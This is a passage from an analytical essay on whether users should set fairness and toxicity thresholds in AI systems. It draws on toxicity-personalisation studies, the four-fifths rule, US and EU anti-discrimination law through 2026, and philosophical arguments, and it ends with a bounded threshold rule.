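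| Dislike weights | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Inferred sensitivity | 0.08 | 0.50 |

Dana's figure is (0.5 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.10)/1.5 = 0.08. Eli's weights are all equal, so his figure is the average insult score of the answers he saw. According to the formula, Eli is six times as sensitive as Dana. Classifier-guided decoding would therefore penalise insulting words six times as strongly for him, although Dana is the one who objects to them.

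Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge that their profiles may reflect exposure to toxic content as much as real sensitivity. A better measure would be how much a person's ratings fall as toxicity rises. Dana's rating drops by ten points for every 0.01 increase in the insult score, while Eli's doesn't change. This measure would still be imperfect, because people also give low ratings to answers that are wrong or boring, and the more insulting answers may have been worse in other ways.

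*Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that learns from both the posts people flag and the posts they don't. Language models score each post on ten dimensions, such as insult and violence, and the system keeps a separate threshold for each user on each dimension. When a user leaves a post unflagged, the system raises any threshold that the post exceeded by more than 0.1. It would therefore come to classify someone like Eli, correctly, as tolerant. The system was up to 32% more accurate than filters that treated everyone alike.

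However, the published rule for flagged posts lowers a threshold only if the post scored below it, so the system can treat a user as more sensitive to the wrong kind of content. Suppose a new user has thresholds of 0.50 for both insult and violence, and flags a post that scores 0.80 for insult and zero for violence. Her insult threshold stays at 0.50, but her violence threshold drops to about 0.35.

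The system also gives more weight to dimensions on which the posts a user has seen vary widely, whether or not she reacted to the differences. If a platform shows her a mixture of peaceful and very violent posts, violence will count for more in her filter even if she never flags any of them.

Systems that infer tolerance could avoid some of these mistakes by letting people see and correct their profiles. Dana would probably notice at once that hers was wrong. In the study by Diaconescu and colleagues, nobody asked the users whether their profiles were accurate.

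### Reading abuse and producing it

A reader who tolerates abuse does not give anyone permission to produce it. A player who sets Bleep to "none" hears everything other players say, but they have no more right to say it than before. Similarly, the comedian who wanted to see threats against her was not inviting them.

Chatbots make this distinction harder to keep, because a setting based on what a person can bear to read also controls what the model writes. Someone with a high tolerance could ask the model for racist insults, then send them to people who never agreed to her setting. Diaconescu and colleagues warn that permissive personalisation could amplify abuse or weaken a model's safeguards, and they want it kept within broader safety limits.

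The re-ranking method treats tolerance of abuse as a preference for it. It sets the toxicity target at 100 minus the user's sensitivity percentile. For someone at the 10th percentile in every category, the target is the 90th percentile of toxicity, so an answer near that level ranks above a much milder one. The chosen answer may still be fairly polite, because the method selects from only eight answers by a model that had safety training. The program could instead treat the profile as an upper limit and penalise only answers that exceed it.

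A chatbot could also have separate settings for showing abuse and for writing it. A moderator may need to read a racist message in full, and a chatbot could quote it to her without being allowed to write new ones. A novelist might need the chatbot to write abusive dialogue for a character, which is a reason to consider the purpose of the text as well as the user's tolerance.

Many people also think that some comments should not be online. When participants in the study by Kumar and colleagues wanted to hide a comment from themselves, they wanted it removed for everyone 70% of the time. But 30% of participants would never remove a comment from a platform, including some who had rated at least one as extremely toxic. Everyone Jhaver and colleagues interviewed agreed that platforms should take down calls to violence, regardless of what individual readers can tolerate. If such a post were hidden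 only from the person it threatens, people who might act on it would still see it.

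## Hiring, where the law sets the threshold

Suppose a recruiter uses a program that scores CVs and has a slider for how much gender may influence the scores. Her setting mainly affects other people, unlike a reader's language filter, and the law protects those people whatever she considers fair. American and European law rarely set a number for such a slider, but they restrict the reasons for moving it and can require the employer to justify the result.

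### The four-fifths rule

The 80% threshold that many fairness tools use comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Four American agencies adopted the guidelines, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work. Under the rule, now in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the agencies compare each race, sex or ethnic group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. They generally regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure substantially disadvantages the group.

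Suppose the recruiter's program selects 100 of 200 men (50%) and 60 of 200 women (30%):

30% / 50% = 0.6

This ratio is below 0.8, so the agencies would generally see adverse impact. The program would have had to select 80 of the women, or 40%, to reach 0.8.

The agencies use this as a rule of thumb for deciding which procedures need a closer look, not as a definition of discrimination. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 may be able to justify the procedure, and the agencies can find adverse impact even when the ratio is above 0.8. The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification* gives the example of an employer who rejects everyone with an arrest record. If this excludes 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of white ones, the selection rates are 90% and 96%, and the ratio is 0.94. The agencies would find adverse impact because Hispanic applicants are two and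 a half times as likely to be rejected and the figures come from a very large sample.

Balanced overall results at the end of the hiring process are no defence either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that Black candidates who had failed the test could still sue. A recruiter therefore can't choose a loose setting for the screening program and rely on later interviews to correct the imbalance.

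With few applicants, the ratio is very unstable. If the program selects five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is again 0.6, but one more woman would raise it to 0.8 and the program would pass. Even a program that gives every applicant a 40% chance would fall below four-fifths, for one sex or the other, in about two-thirds of batches this small. With 200 men and 200 women, that would happen about 7% of the time.

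The agencies allow for this. In another of their examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%), a ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black rate would have been higher than the white rate. The agencies wouldn't assume adverse impact from such figures without other evidence. They may look at results over a longer period, or at another employer's results if it used the procedure in the same way. But a year of results is hard to interpret if the recruiter kept moving the threshold slider.

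### Disparate impact after the 2025 executive order

The four-fifths rule is used to apply a doctrine called disparate impact, under which a hiring practice can be unlawful even if nobody intended to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employer required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both excluded Black applicants disproportionately. The Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited these requirements.

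Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991. An applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can win by identifying an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt.

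The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how these rules could apply to hiring software. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to avoid relying on disparate impact as far as possible (Executive Order 14281). Under its *National Enforcement Plan* (2026), the EEOC will not start or continue any lawsuit based on disparate impact, and will eliminate it from investigations "to the maximum degree possible". It will concentrate on disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex.

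On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, went further and concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the 1978 Guidelines are unconstitutional. It argues that almost every hiring procedure affects some groups more than others, so employers who fear liability for unequal results will start making decisions by race. On this argument, the government would then be encouraging discrimination that the Constitution forbids it to practise.

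The Office of Legal Counsel accepts part of the doctrine. It would use unequal results to detect probable intentional discrimination, and it reads the three steps in Title VII much more favourably to employers. It presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are job related. In the Justice Department's summary, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. The applicant has to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an alternative would work just as well.

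The last requirement could matter a great deal for adjustable software, because a stricter setting is an obvious alternative. An applicant could run the program at both settings and compare the results. The stricter setting might greatly narrow the gap between men and women while slightly reducing accuracy, as the profession classifier's threshold did. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, even that small loss might defeat the applicant's claim, because an employer can reject an alternative that is less effective, more costly or more burdensome. A court that read "equally effective" more loosely could decide otherwise.

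According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former EEOC leaders object that the opinion relies heavily on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case about firefighters. The majority in that case reconciled the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact without striking down either. The objection is serious, although the majority left the constitutional question open, as the Office of Legal Counsel points out.

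The agencies have meanwhile withdrawn much of their older guidance. In June 2026 the EEOC voted to rescind its guidelines on affirmative action, and in October it announced that it had rescinded its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records. NT Lakis reported that the Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal hiring, removed references to the 1978 Guidelines from its regulations, effective 31 July. In December, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year. Its investigators had often used those reports to decide which employers to examine.

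The EEOC also plans to rescind the 1978 Guidelines. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency plans to issue a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. Rescission would remove the detailed instructions that employers have used to show that a test is valid, but it would not change Title VII.

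Applicants can still sue. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) stresses that the opinion neither amends Title VII nor ends claims by private plaintiffs or under state law. The opinion also doesn't cover age discrimination, which falls under a different federal statute. In 2025, a federal court in California allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue an age claim together against a maker of hiring software in *Mobley v. Workday*. A recruiter who loosened her program's fairness threshold because the EEOC had lost interest in disparate impact would run a considerable risk of being sued.

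### States and New York City

Several states have gone in the opposite direction from the federal government. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect. It also bars them from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected characteristic and requires them to tell people when they use AI in hiring decisions. California's rules, in force since October 2025, apply its discrimination law to automated decision systems and require employers to keep the related records for four years. An employer's efforts to test for bias, or the lack of them, can count as evidence in a case. New Jersey's detailed rules on disparate impact, adopted in December 2025, also cover automated hiring tools.

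New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, relies on disclosure. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, such as Black women. For a tool that selects people, this is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, as in the four-fifths rule. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the overall median. Auditors may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids some of the least reliable figures but hides how the tool treats small minorities.

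Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the invented recruiter's employer would publish a ratio of 0.6 for women and could, under that law, keep using the program. Federal, state and other city laws still apply, and the published figure might help an applicant bring a case. Local Law 144 covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a person's judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool whose score counts for no more than any other factor can fall outside the law.

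An annual audit suits a program with a fixed threshold better than one that lets users adjust the threshold with a slider. If ten recruiters each choose a setting, the audit may combine all their decisions into one ratio that doesn't match any single recruiter's results. The employer could ask the auditor to test each permitted setting separately, although the law doesn't expressly require it.

### The EU AI Act

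The EU AI Act classifies software for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk. Like Local Law 144, it sets no maximum gap between groups. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must check its data for possible biases and act to prevent or reduce them. It must also manage other risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system, and tell applicants that it is using the system.

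These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2027 for hiring systems. Existing EU equality law applies in the meantime. It prohibits indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

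The Act affects who controls the slider. A provider can test a range of settings in advance and let employers choose within it. But an employer that makes a substantial modification, one the provider's original assessment did not foresee, can take on the provider's duties. Most employers would want to avoid that, so they would have good reason to stay within the tested range.

### Customers who prefer someone else

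A recruiter might say that she doesn't object to women herself, but that clients prefer men and the program should reflect this. American and European courts have rejected that kind of excuse.

In 1967 Celio Diaz applied to be a flight cabin attendant at Pan American World Airways. The airline refused him because it hired only women for the job. Title VII allows an employer to require a particular sex where sex is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning the business genuinely needs it. The trial court ruled for Pan Am after hearing that passengers strongly preferred women and that women were generally better at reassuring anxious passengers.

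The federal court of appeals reversed this in *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways* (1971). It held that an employer can exclude one sex only if hiring both would undermine the essence of the business. For an airline, that essence is safe transport, and a more pleasant cabin is secondary. The court thought it would be "totally anomalous" to let customers' prejudices decide whether the exclusion was valid, since the Act was largely meant to overcome such prejudices. It added that Pan Am could consider whether individual applicants, including men, were good at comforting passengers.

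Customer preference can still count in narrow circumstances. The court in *Diaz* accepted that it might matter if a company could not otherwise provide its primary service. A theatre, for example, may hire a woman to play a female part. This exception covers sex, religion and national origin, but never race. The Office of Legal Counsel, though hostile to the 1978 Guidelines, agrees that acting on the racial preferences of clients, customers or coworkers is intentional discrimination.

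The EU Court of Justice reached a similar result in *Bougnaoui* (2017). Asma Bougnaoui, who wore an Islamic headscarf, was a design engineer at the French consultancy Micropole. A client she had visited complained that the headscarf had upset some of its staff and asked for "no veil next time". Micropole asked her to agree to this and dismissed her when she refused.

EU law allows employers to treat people differently based on a "genuine and determining occupational requirement". The court held that such a requirement must arise objectively from the nature of the work or the context in which someone does it. An employer's willingness to satisfy a customer who doesn't want to deal with a woman in a headscarf does not qualify.

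The protection is weaker if the employer has a general rule against visible political, philosophical and religious signs. In *Achbita*, decided on the same day, the court held that such a rule is not direct discrimination if the employer applies it to everyone, and that the employer may be able to justify its indirect effects. In *WABE* (2021), the court required employers to show a genuine need for such a rule, but said that customers' legitimate wishes could be relevant to that need. So a customer's preference may help justify a neutrality policy for all staff, even though it cannot justify singling out one worker.

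None of these cases involved software, but the reasoning carries over fairly easily. If a recruiter loosens the gender threshold because a client wants men, she is using the slider to carry out the client's preference. If she loosens it because the program then predicts performance more accurately, the argument is more likely to be about disparate impact and business necessity. Her own tolerance for bias is no better an excuse than the client's. A client's preference at least affects the company's income, and *Diaz* shows that even this usually doesn't justify discrimination.

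### When a stricter setting is lawful

Employers can choose to be stricter than the law requires. Most of the lay people in the credit study wanted tolerances below the customary ones, and a recruiter who agrees with them could try to keep the gap between men and women well below what the four-fifths rule permits. She could also protect attributes that the law doesn't, by telling the program to ignore career gaps or a hobby such as golf for every applicant if they have nothing to do with the job.

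How the program narrows the gap matters more than the number on the slider. In the example with 200 men and 200 women, suppose everyone needs a score of 70. The program could lower the women's cut-off to 64, which brings in 20 more women and raises the ratio to 0.8. But the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cut-offs, or adjusting scores, on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A CV score may or may not count as such a test, but Sakata and Fukuchi's method, which gives each group its own cut-off, would be very risky in hiring.

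Alternatively, the program could stop deducting points for career gaps. Some men would benefit too, and every applicant would face the same rule and cut-off. This is much easier to defend, especially if gaps do not predict performance. The profession classifier's word penalties also apply to everyone's biography. Correcting a single output, as in InterFair, is riskier. A recruiter who tells the program to ignore a gap on one woman's CV but leaves the deduction on a man's may be treating him worse because of his sex.

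Timing also matters. In *Ricci*, New Haven gave firefighters exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of white candidates and 32% of Black candidates passed, a ratio of 0.54. The city threw out the results of both exams because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. Firefighters who had done well sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them. To take such a step because of race, an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and failing the four-fifths rule is not enough by itself.

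The majority also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. This gives recruiters a legal reason to fix the standard before seeing any results, as Jafta and colleagues recommend for audits. A recruiter who chooses a stricter setting before the applications arrive is in a better position than one who sees a list with too few women and moves the slider until it looks right, because the second recruiter has changed particular people's chances after learning who they were.

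Even advance planning has become less legally certain under current federal policy. The Office of Legal Counsel considers a neutral measure discriminatory if its purpose is to change the racial balance. EEOC chair Andrea Lucas told NPR that a decision is unlawful if race or sex motivates it "in whole or in part". On this view, an employer can safely stop penalising career gaps because they are irrelevant, but doing so to hire more women may be unlawful. Supreme Court decisions from 1979 and 1987 allow some voluntary affirmative action. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that the EEOC did not overturn those decisions by withdrawing its own guidelines. But an employer who relies on the decisions now should still expect the EEOC to disagree.

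EU law gives employers somewhat more freedom to favour an under-represented sex, but the preference cannot be automatic. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a Bremen rule that gave women automatic priority over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule from another German state because that rule required an objective assessment of each candidate and allowed a man to be chosen for reasons specific to him. A program that adds points to every woman's score goes further than the Bremen rule, because it can put a woman ahead of a better-qualified man.

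## When a user should be allowed to set the threshold

A recruiter has little legal freedom to apply her own tolerance for bias at work, but nobody would object if she told a film site to ignore her gender. The table compares the cases by who chooses, who is affected by the result and whether anyone can reverse it.

| Case | Who sets the threshold | Who bears the result | What it changes | Stated or inferred | Can it be undone? |
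|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profession classifier | Developer | People in the biographies | Penalties on words in training | Stated | Only by retraining |
| InterFair | Developer, with user corrections to one output | The person in the biography | Word scores | Stated in comments | Yes, and the next biography starts afresh |
| Credit-rating studies | Lay participants | Nobody, as the model stayed the same | The verdict on the model | Stated | Nothing to undo |
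| Loan model retrained on feedback | Nobody directly | Loan applicants | The whole model | Inferred from "unfair" marks | The last change, in one study |
| Model with an adjustable trade-off | Whoever operates it | People the model judges | The balance of accuracy and fairness | Stated | The setting, but not past decisions |
| Film recommender with switches | User picks attributes, developer picks strength | The user, and film-makers indirectly | What the system uses about the user | Stated | Yes |
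| Kiva recommender | The system, from past loans | Borrowers | The bonus for new regions | Inferred | Only by lending differently |
| Bleep | Player | The same player | What the player hears | Stated | Yes |
| Chatbot adjusted for toxicity | The system, from ratings | The user, and anyone who receives the text | The wording of answers | Inferred | No user control |
| Hiring software | Employer, within the law | Applicants | Who gets through | Stated | The setting, but a rejected applicant may have to sue |

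Bleep and the film recommender are the only cases in which the person who chooses the setting also experiences most of its effects. In lending and hiring, the effects fall on someone else, who may not know that the setting exists.

Changing a setting back does not always undo its effects. A bank can readjust its model in a second, but the people it has already refused still have no loan. Inferred settings are also difficult to correct because the user may never find out about them.

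### Disagreement does not decide who chooses

People who want to give users control often start from the fact that opinions about fairness differ. Majumder and colleagues conclude their InterFair paper by writing, "Debiasing is a subjective task, and users can take the higher agency". This conflates three claims: that people disagree about how much bias is acceptable, that no threshold is correct for everyone, and that the user has the authority to choose. The credit studies and the toxicity ratings amply confirm the first.

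There may be a correct threshold even though people disagree about it, as they do about many questions that have answers. Some of the disagreement in the credit studies may have come from missing information. For example, participants did not know how much a strict tolerance would reduce accuracy, and their answers might have been closer together if they had.

Even if no threshold is correct for everyone, the user isn't necessarily entitled to choose one. Neither side of the road is the correct one to drive on, but drivers can't each pick a side. Similarly, a bank that runs one model for all its customers can't let each loan officer pick a threshold. If the bank could use a different threshold for every loan, the applicant or a regulator might have as much claim to choose it as the loan officer.

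Someone who doubts that any threshold is correct has no more reason to trust the loan officer's choice than the regulator's. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued similarly about censorship in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981). A British government committee had recommended tolerating most pornography, partly because nobody can know in advance which ways of living will turn out to be good. Dworkin objected that this uncertainty casts as much doubt on the value of being free to read pornography as on the value of banning it.

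A person can also have the authority to decide a question that has a correct answer. A patient may refuse a treatment she ought to accept, and a viewer may choose film settings she'll later regret. Supporters of user control therefore don't need to claim that fairness is subjective.

### Three readings of one disagreement

In the credit study's team discussions, one member would accept no gap between subgroups, while a teammate would accept a gap of 30 points. Philosophers would interpret this disagreement differently depending on their views of morality.

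A realist about fairness believes that at least one of the two is mistaken, whatever either of them thinks. She would want to know why the groups' approval rates differ and how much harm the gap does. She can accept different thresholds for different purposes, since a gap that is unfair in lending might be harmless in a list of films. She might also let people choose for themselves, either because she is unsure who is right or because she thinks people should be free to make some mistakes.

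For a relativist, both members may be right, each by their own standards or their community's. This seems to favour personal settings, but applicants have standards too. If a 30-point gap is acceptable by the loan officer's standards and unacceptable by an applicant's, relativism gives no reason to prefer the officer's. A relativist also can't insist that everyone respect other people's settings, because that rule would hold only for those who accept it.

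A political liberal sets aside the question of who is right. John Rawls, who developed this view, thought that reasonable people in a free society will always hold different moral outlooks. Because they still share institutions, they need rules they can justify to one another. The two team members may both be reasonable, and the bank has to justify its threshold to whichever of them loses. But a political liberal would not make the same allowance for someone who accepts the gap because he thinks women matter less.

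All three could let a viewer adjust her own film list, but none has a reason to let the loan officer set the threshold just because he and the applicant disagree.

### Deciding with the people affected

In *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, Wong starts from political liberalism and argues that choosing a fairness standard is a political task. One of his examples is the dispute over COMPAS, an American tool for estimating the risk of reoffending. Its maker, Northpointe, argued that it was fair because people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate, whatever their race. The news organisation ProPublica objected that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white ones to have been rated medium or high risk. When groups reoffend at different rates, a tool can't meet both standards except in unrealistic cases, such as perfect prediction.

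Each standard serves somebody's interests. A judge wants a high score to mean a high risk, while a defendant who won't reoffend wants no greater chance of a wrong rating than anyone else has. Wong therefore appeals to the all-affected principle, the democratic idea that people should have a say, directly or through representatives, in decisions that significantly affect them.

Wong's procedure adapts a framework that Norman Daniels and James Sabin devised for health services, which have to refuse some treatments even though patients disagree about priorities. The framework requires decision-makers to publish their decisions, with reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant. People must be able to challenge the decisions and get them revised, and public regulation must enforce these conditions. Wong adds that a company's use of an algorithm is illegitimate if the company fails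 to explain in plain language who gains and who loses from it.

Critics complain that Daniels and Sabin leave "fair-minded" undefined. Wong draws on an alternative from the philosopher Gabriele Badano, who argues that decision-makers should look for the option most acceptable to the people who find the decision hardest to accept. Suppose a 10-point tolerance would leave some creditworthy women without loans, while a 2-point tolerance would slightly raise everyone's interest rate. The 2-point tolerance probably does better on this test, because paying slightly more interest is a weaker complaint than being unable to borrow.

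This procedure doesn't produce a threshold by itself. The small teams in the credit study agreed on metrics without settling a tolerance, and a public process would involve far more people and interests. But the process is needed only to set a shared standard and revise it from time to time, so viewers could still change their own film settings without a public consultation.

Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, argues that decision-makers owe the people they judge a justification. He thinks it should meet the standard of public reason, which broadly means appealing to principles that people with different moral outlooks can share. A loan officer who tells an applicant that he is personally comfortable with a 15-point gap has not given her such a justification.

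### Control over one's own experience

The case for user control is much stronger when the output mainly affects the user. Dworkin defends a "right to moral independence", under which people should not be disadvantaged merely because officials or fellow citizens disapprove of how they live their own lives. This holds even if the disapproval is justified and society would be better off without the behaviour. A film site would violate the spirit of this right if it stopped a woman from asking for romances aimed at women because its developers found them demeaning. The comparison is loose, since Dworkin was mainly concerned with the law and a viewer can switch to another site.

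The right still allows restrictions that prevent harm to others. If pornography caused violent crime, Dworkin would accept that as a possible reason to restrict it. Similarly, if users were sending abusive chatbot output to strangers, the company could tighten its permissive settings without judging the character of anyone who liked reading such text.

*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) lists autonomy among the benefits of adapting language models to their users, but says people gain it only if the system protects their personal data well enough for them to take part without pressure. Kiva's lenders gain little autonomy from a bias tolerance the system infers from their past loans, because they never chose it.

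No film-maker has a right to be watched by a particular viewer, even though film recommendations affect film-makers too. If a whole group of film-makers is losing its audience, the platform can adjust its overall recommendations and still let individual viewers choose.

### What the user knows

Users may also know things that the developer doesn't. A nurse can explain that "midwifery" describes a qualification, and a Black player knows which friends he doesn't mind hearing a slur from. A developer who sets one rule for everyone can't take this into account.

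Local knowledge is a weaker argument for letting users set the threshold when the decisions are about other people. A loan officer who knows that an applicant's employment gap was parental leave can report that fact and let someone else set the threshold. The fact is a good reason to correct the applicant's file, or to stop penalising such gaps for everyone, but it doesn't show that the bank should tolerate more influence of gender on its lending decisions.

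### The values inside a default

Setting the threshold involves a value judgment even when the developer does it. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that scientists can never completely verify a hypothesis, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. People reasonably want more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of such a mistake "inductive risk".

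In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas finds the same risk in earlier choices, such as which method to use and how to classify the data. She discusses studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. A stricter standard of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. Only a better experiment, perhaps with more animals, can reduce both errors. Yet researchers usually take the standard from their field's tradition or from a software package, much as developers adopt Fairlearn's preset of one percentage point.

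Language models also contain such judgements, because developers train them on people's ratings of their answers. Kirk and colleagues cite one project in which five contractors supplied half the data and another in which about 20 workers supplied 80%. They call this "implicit personalisation", since the model adapts to the views of a few workers even if no user has changed a setting.

People can have good reasons to want different cut-offs. Suppose a system estimates the probability p that gender improperly influenced an output. If the bias is real, leaving the output alone has a cost m. If there is no bias, correcting the output has a cost c. The average cost of leaving it alone is p × m, and the average cost of correcting it is (1 − p) × c. Correction is therefore worthwhile when:

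p > c / (c + m)

A recruiter might think that missing a qualified woman is nine times as bad as reading an unsuitable CV. She should then correct the output whenever p is above 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. An economist who counts professions and considers both errors equally bad should correct it only when p is above 0.5. Given the same evidence, with p at 0.3, only the recruiter should correct the output.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) used this kind of reasoning to answer Rudner. Evidence that a batch of polio vaccine is safe might be good enough to give it to pet monkeys but not to children, and a scientist may not know who will receive it. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report probabilities rather than accept or reject hypotheses. By analogy, a developer could display the estimated influence of gender and let each user choose the cut-off.

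This is a good argument against a single cut-off, but it leaves the developer with more responsibility than it might seem. Rudner anticipated the reply and pointed out that anyone who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is right. A developer has to choose the gender labels, the training data and the bias measure before there is a number to display, and users can't easily redo those choices. Douglas thinks scientists are responsible for the predictable consequences of their errors. If she is right, a developer who adds a slider remains partly responsible for the harm people predictably do with it.

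The formula also doesn't specify whose costs to count. A loan officer may lose nothing when bias is missed, so she could easily set m too low. A viewer bears the costs of both errors in her film list, so she has good reason to choose the cut-off herself.

### Preferences about other people

The most direct objection to letting users set the threshold in lending is that applicants have no say. Wong cites moral philosophers who think it is wrong, other things being equal, to impose a significant risk on people without their consent. A loan officer who loosens the threshold imposes such a risk on applicants.

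A supporter of user control could reply that the applicants never agreed to the developer's threshold either. No bank could get every applicant to consent to the same number, and Wong notes doubts about whether individual consent makes sense for decisions that affect many people. This is a fair point against unaccountable developers, but it is no reason to trust the loan officer more. She may be harder to hold to account, since a bank with hundreds of officers would have hundreds of settings to examine.

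Dworkin gives another reason to discount the officer's preference. His essay *The DeFunis Case* (The New York Review of Books, February 1976) distinguishes personal preferences, which are about what someone wants for herself, from external preferences, which are about what other people should get.

Suppose a town can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre. Forty people would use the pool, 45 would use the theatre, and 15 would use neither but want the pool because they admire athletes. The pool wins by 55 to 45 if the council counts every preference, but the theatre wins by 45 to 40 if it counts only what people want for themselves. Dworkin calls counting every preference a form of double counting, because the swimmers benefit from their admirers' preferences as well as their own.

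The consequences are worse when the external preference is contempt. In the 1940s, the University of Texas Law School refused a Black applicant named Sweatt because state law allowed only white students to attend. Dworkin imagines an unprejudiced committee defending this policy on economic grounds, arguing that law firms would lose business if they hired Black lawyers and that former students would stop donating to a school that admitted Black students. These predictions might have been accurate, but Sweatt's chances would still have depended on other people's contempt for him, and Dworkin concludes that the policy violated Sweatt's right to be treated as an equal.

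Dworkin's objection applies if the only reason for a threshold is that the loan officer prefers it, even though he was writing about institutions that justify policies by adding up preferences, which a slider doesn't do. The officer's preference is external because it concerns how the bank treats strangers. Averaging all the officers' preferences wouldn't solve this, because women's chances of a loan would still depend on what the staff thought of them.

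Some preferences seem personal but rest on contempt for other people. Dworkin's example is a white student who wants only white classmates. A social network user who asks not to see accounts run by Black people has a similar preference, as does a hiring client who wants to deal only with men. A platform can let people decide whom to follow without treating such preferences as a reason to show Black users to fewer people overall.

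One reader objected that charity and welfare programmes also depend on external preferences. Replying in The New York Review of Books that July, Dworkin agreed that such preferences are not bad in themselves and said that nobody could be a liberal without some. But he argued that their popularity cannot justify a policy. A welfare programme may be fair whether or not most people support it.

This reply makes it hard to justify letting loan officers tighten the threshold but not loosen it. A preference for greater equality between other people is also external, so an officer has no more authority to impose it than to impose a preference for less. The bank needs an independent reason for the stricter threshold, for instance that the existing gap reflects past discrimination. If that reason is good, it probably applies to every applicant, not only to those who meet a particular officer.

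### Prejudice that looks like tolerance

"Tolerance" here measures how much disadvantage someone will accept, often for somebody else, although the word can make a loose setting sound generous. A loan officer might choose 15 points because the sample is small, because she values accuracy or because she thinks women should not borrow money, and no one could tell her reason from the number alone.

Asking users for their reasons would help a little, but a prejudiced user can give a respectable reason. Filtering out hostile feedback, as in the InterFair study, may also remove sincere opinions.

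Kirk and colleagues worry that personalisation can reinforce prejudice, because a system that learns from someone's feedback may increasingly confirm what that person already thinks. A limit that applies to everybody deals with part of the problem without guessing at motives, since a prejudiced officer can do less damage if no officer can accept more than a five-point gap.

### Personalisation within bounds

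Kirk and colleagues propose such limits for language models. They distinguish between which aspects of a model users may change and how far users may change them. A user might be allowed to make a model sarcastic but not racist. She might also get a model that takes her side in politics, but only within liberal democratic values.

The framework has three tiers. The top tier restricts content that is very likely to be illegal, such as threats of violence, and the company that provides the model must enforce these restrictions. The middle tier contains rules that this company or the maker of an application may add, such as a requirement that the model present several viewpoints on a controversial question. The bottom tier contains the user's own preferences. No tier can override the ones above it. The model would usually refuse a request that broke a top-tier rule, but it could respond to a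 breach of a middle-tier rule with a warning or an offer of support.

This tiered structure is sensible for fairness settings too, but it assigns roles to the model provider, the application provider and the user, and none to the affected person. A job applicant has to rely on the law or the companies' own rules to protect her, and legal protection can weaken quickly, as federal policy on disparate impact shows. A procedure like Wong's could give affected people a say in the upper tiers.

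### Tightening and loosening

A lower threshold is stricter, so a floor on fairness takes the form of a maximum threshold. If F is that maximum and U is the user's setting, the system applies:

T = min(F, U)

U stays at its default value until the user chooses another. Users can tighten the threshold from there, but they can loosen it only if the default is below F, and then only as far as F.

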